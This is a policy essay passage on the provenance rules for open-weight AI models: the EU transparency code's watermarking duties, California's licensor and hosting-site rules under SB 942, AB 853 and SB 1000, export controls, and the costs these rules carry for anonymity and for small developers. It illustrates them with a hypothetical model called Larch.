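Article 50 of the Act, which has no exemption for open models, requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that machines can detect them. The code of practice for complying with it applies to marks on a model's outputs, but its first version would also have applied to the weights.

The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) stated that signatories who supply models to other providers "will implement relevant marking techniques at the model level". JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that, for open-weight models, the draft called for structural marks encoded in the weights during training, to make compliance easier for the companies that build on them. Under the draft, a developer such as Larch's maker would have embedded one text watermark in the model,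 and every chatbot built on Larch would have inherited it.

The second draft of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* appeared in March 2026 and eased the obligations on model providers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. The final version followed on 10 June 2026. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must meet and "encouraged" for voluntary ones. Companies that supply only a model may join the code, which "encourages" them to add marks at the model level. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) calls this a significant change from the first draft and observes that it fits the AI Act better, because Article 50 puts duties on systems, not models.

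The final code still matters to someone who builds a chatbot on Larch:

- He must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens. One layer of marking is enough for such text, because it can't carry metadata, whereas images, audio and video generally need both a watermark and signed metadata.
- He can rely on a mark that Larch's maker put in the weights, but he remains responsible if it doesn't work.
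- Where he does sign metadata, he must protect the signing key, except where the setting makes this impossible. The code's example is a model that runs locally, which is how many people use open weights.

The chatbot provider's responsibility for an inherited mark could be a serious problem, because fine-tuning can badly weaken a text watermark. A mark that met the code's standard when Larch came out might fail it in the customer-service version. The provider would have to repeat the detection test after each change, as well as the safety test, or use a separate program to mark the text as the model writes it. The separate program is usually simpler for a company that controls its own server. The mark in the weights helps most with people who run a copy of Larch and take no steps to mark its text, and these people are the least likely to have signed the code.

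The code is voluntary, and signing it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, but the duty it helps companies meet is binding. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), Article 50 has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work with one another by 2 February 2027. Neither the Act nor the code requires a mark that identifies the weights themselves.

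### California's rules for licensors and hubs

California law goes further than EU law in one respect, by imposing duties on people who license models and on sites that host them. The legislature has rewritten these duties twice.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | SB 942 requires hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio from systems with over a million monthly users. It was to start on 1 January 2026. |
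| 13 October 2025 | AB 853 moves the start to 2 August 2026 and adds a duty for hosting sites. |
| 30 September 2026 | SB 1000 removes the user threshold and rewrites the licensors' duties, with immediate effect. |
| 1 January 2027 | The duty for hosting sites begins. |

The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time, and a unique identifier. Larch-8B writes only text, so this duty doesn't affect its output. Suppose the company also publishes Larch-Image, which makes pictures, and a design firm modifies it so that the disclosures disappear.

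The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) required a company that knew a licensee had removed a model's disclosures to revoke the licence within 96 hours. Under SB 1000, whose enacted text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. A licensee that gets a notice has 96 hours to restore the disclosures or stop using the model, and to report which it did. If it does neither, or sends no report, the company must tell the state's Attorney General.

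These duties apply only if the company knows that an identifiable licensee made the change. The law also explicitly exempts the company from monitoring or investigating anyone. This protects developers from an impossible task, but it also weakens the case for watermarks and lineage tests, because a company that finds a match and learns who is behind it may face a 72-hour deadline, while one that never looks for modified copies has nothing to report.

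The hosting rule has a similar gap. Under AGORA's text of *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a site that offers source code or weights for download may not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. This rule concerned the models of a few large companies until SB 1000 removed the user threshold, and it could now cover any public image, audio or video model. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post written before the bill passed, predicts that hubs will respond with filters, regional blocks or a demand that every uploader attest to compliance. A signed statement from the uploader would be an obvious way for a hub to protect itself, but it would be only as reliable as the uploader.

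It is also unclear what an open-weight developer has to do. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but the whole duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. The blog post argues that no disclosure is hard to remove when the user has the weights. The text doesn't settle whether the feasibility clause excuses open models from the requirement or publishing them becomes illegal. The first reading seems more likely, since the legislature kept a set of rules for sites that host weights. A court would then have to decide how much protection a mark in the weights must provide.

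### The dispute over ending a licence

The June draft of SB 1000 would have required licensors to revoke the licence of any licensee who broke the rules, with no option to send a notice first. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable, and that people share code on that basis. They wanted developers to be required only to tell users about good practice in the documentation, which they described as the EU code's approach. They argued that anyone who modifies and deploys a model is already subject to the law directly.

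Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected this on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. He wrote that permissive licences let a publisher add terms, and that the GPL already ends for anyone who breaks it. He also argued that no widely used generative AI system is free software anyway. That last argument is weaker for image models, because some have weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, even though their training data is secret. His point about added terms holds for a new release, but new terms can't change the permission that came with copies people already have.

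WITNESS (2026), the human-rights group Kühn persuaded, helps people document abuses on video. It told the bill's sponsor that ending licences is the only tool that works once a model has left the developer's control. In its experience, records mostly disappear after the developer has done its part. WITNESS also proposed that a system that crops or converts a marked image should create a new disclosure linking back to the old one, which is signature chaining applied to images instead of models.

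The legislature didn't adopt the chaining proposal, and it made ending a licence one of two options rather than a duty. A developer can instead leave an irrevocable licence in place and send a notice, while the state can pursue the modifier, who faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation. Enforcement still depends on someone connecting the modified model to both its parent and a named person.

### Export controls and models from China

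The wider US debate in 2026 has been about who should have access to powerful models and whose models Americans should use. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two closed models from Anthropic. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that both went offline worldwide for 18 days. The free-market institute argues that this helped Chinese open-weight developers and showed foreign customers that Washington can shut off US models.

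Nobody can switch off published weights in this way, and advocates of open models count that as a strength. An August open letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) says that US leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem, not on one frontier model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says the greatest single potential threat to that leadership is new policies that impede such an ecosystem. Labels and signatures fit this position because they leave the user in control. Encrypted weights are harder to reconcile with it, because if every copy of Larch had to renew its permission with a key service in the United States, one government order to that service could disable them all.

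Just Security calls export controls on open models porous and likely to disrupt innovation, and notes that the Biden administration's rule on exporting weights covered only closed models. Better provenance records would do little to make such controls harder to evade. A hub could block exact copies of a controlled model by their hashes, and a lineage test might find some quantized or fine-tuned versions. But a foreign buyer who already has the file doesn't need a hub and has a strong reason to hide where the file came from. The records would mostly help exporters who want to comply and need to know whether the model in their product is controlled.

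China may restrict access from its side. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and that a ban on public release was among the options. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS interprets draft export controls that Beijing has announced as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. American companies could keep using the copies they have, but they might not get successors or fixes. They would need to know which of their products are built on Qwen, Kimi or GLM, including products they bought from others. A bill of materials that names every parent model would let them find out quickly.

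Rules based on country of origin depend most on provenance. The publisher's address is a poor guide to a model's origin because, as Chang and colleagues' study of Nemotron and Qwen illustrates, some of NVIDIA's models began as Alibaba's. If a US agency banned Chinese models from its offices, it would have to decide whether the ban covered a fine-tuned Qwen from an American company, a merge with one Qwen parent, or a model merely trained on text generated by Qwen.

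The answer depends on what worries the agency. If it fears hidden behaviour planted in the weights, a lineage record would be useful, though testing the model itself would be better. If it fears that data will flow to China, it should ask where the model runs, because weights on the agency's own server don't send data anywhere by themselves. An origin label could then give false comfort, since an American model on a foreign server might be a greater risk than a Chinese model on the agency's own.

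A third group would set conditions by risk instead of nationality. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes release tiers tied to safety rather than a choice between open and closed. Assigning a tier requires test results for the exact files being released. If Larch qualifies for open release on its safety score, the customer-service version, which scored lower, may belong in a stricter tier. Unless someone tested derivatives, such a rule would in practice apply only to the original.

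Free-speech law could limit all of these proposals. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a US appeal court held that the constitution protects source code as speech. Weights are a harder case because nobody writes them, which also weakens their claim to copyright. A duty to publish a provenance record raises a different question because it compels speech. US courts accept required statements of plain fact about a product more readily than required opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeal court sided against a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. A required statement that a model is "unsafe for medical use" would be easier to challenge than "Fine-tuned from Larch-8B", which looks like a plain fact.

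### Costs to openness

Publishers could lose their anonymity. Someone who releases a model that writes about a banned religion, or a researcher who publishes a version that exposes a company's mistakes, may have good reasons not to use their real names. California's law requires the disclosure to include the provider's name. If the blog post is right that anyone who publishes a fine-tuned image model is now a provider, every picture that strangers make with a hobbyist's model would have to include her name. The same law stops verification tools from showing personal information without consent, so it isn't clear that anyone could read the name.

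Signatures don't require a real name. A publisher can sign with a key linked to a pseudonym, and users can tell that the person behind version 1 also made version 2. They can't take her to court, but a hospital could require named signers for medical products while everyone else decides for themselves. A rule could also let a hub hold her real name in confidence, which would hide it from the public but not from the hub or a government that orders the hub to hand it over.

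Hubs would gain power in other ways. A hub whose badge users trust decides whose signatures count, and one that runs lineage tests decides which matches justify removing a model. A cautious hub may remove a lawful model because that is easier than arguing with a regulator. Defenders of binding can reply that hubs already choose what to host, and that open formats reduce their power. The hospital can check a signature without asking Hugging Face, and several registries can hold records for the same model. This reply is convincing for signatures but less so for ecosystem-wide lineage tests, which need access to millions of weight files and therefore favour whoever already stores them.

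The burden on small developers depends on what a rule requires. Recording a model's parent and licence takes minutes, and software can do part of it. Testing every derivative could cost more than making it. California counts each day of a provider's violation separately, so a student who left a non-compliant image model online for 30 days could in theory owe $150,000. SB 1000 does let providers point to someone else's verification tool instead of building their own.

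SB 942's size threshold of a million monthly users suits online services better than weights. Larch's maker can't count the people who run copies on their own machines, and download counts are a poor substitute because one company's server may fetch the same file a thousand times. Automatic forms on the hub would probably help more than a size threshold. In Xu and colleagues' simulation of hub rules, compulsory declaration did more than inherited licences, and each declaration would take little work if the software suggested the answers.

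False accusations are the most serious harm because they hurt people who did nothing wrong. Upstage had the staff and training logs to defeat the claim against its Solar model within three days, but a lone developer may have neither. California gives a licensor the same amount of time, 72 hours, to act once it knows of a violation. A company that treated a high similarity score as knowledge of a violation might end an innocent user's licence before anyone had checked the score.

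A hub would reduce the risk of wrongly identifying a model as a copy if it ran a second test and let the publisher respond before issuing a warning or removing the model. It could also record the cases it got wrong, so that outsiders can estimate the false-positive rate on real disputes. The delay would leave a true copy up a little longer, which does limited harm when other people already have the file. Delay would matter more for a model made to produce abuse images, but a hub can remove that model for what it does, without proving where it came from.
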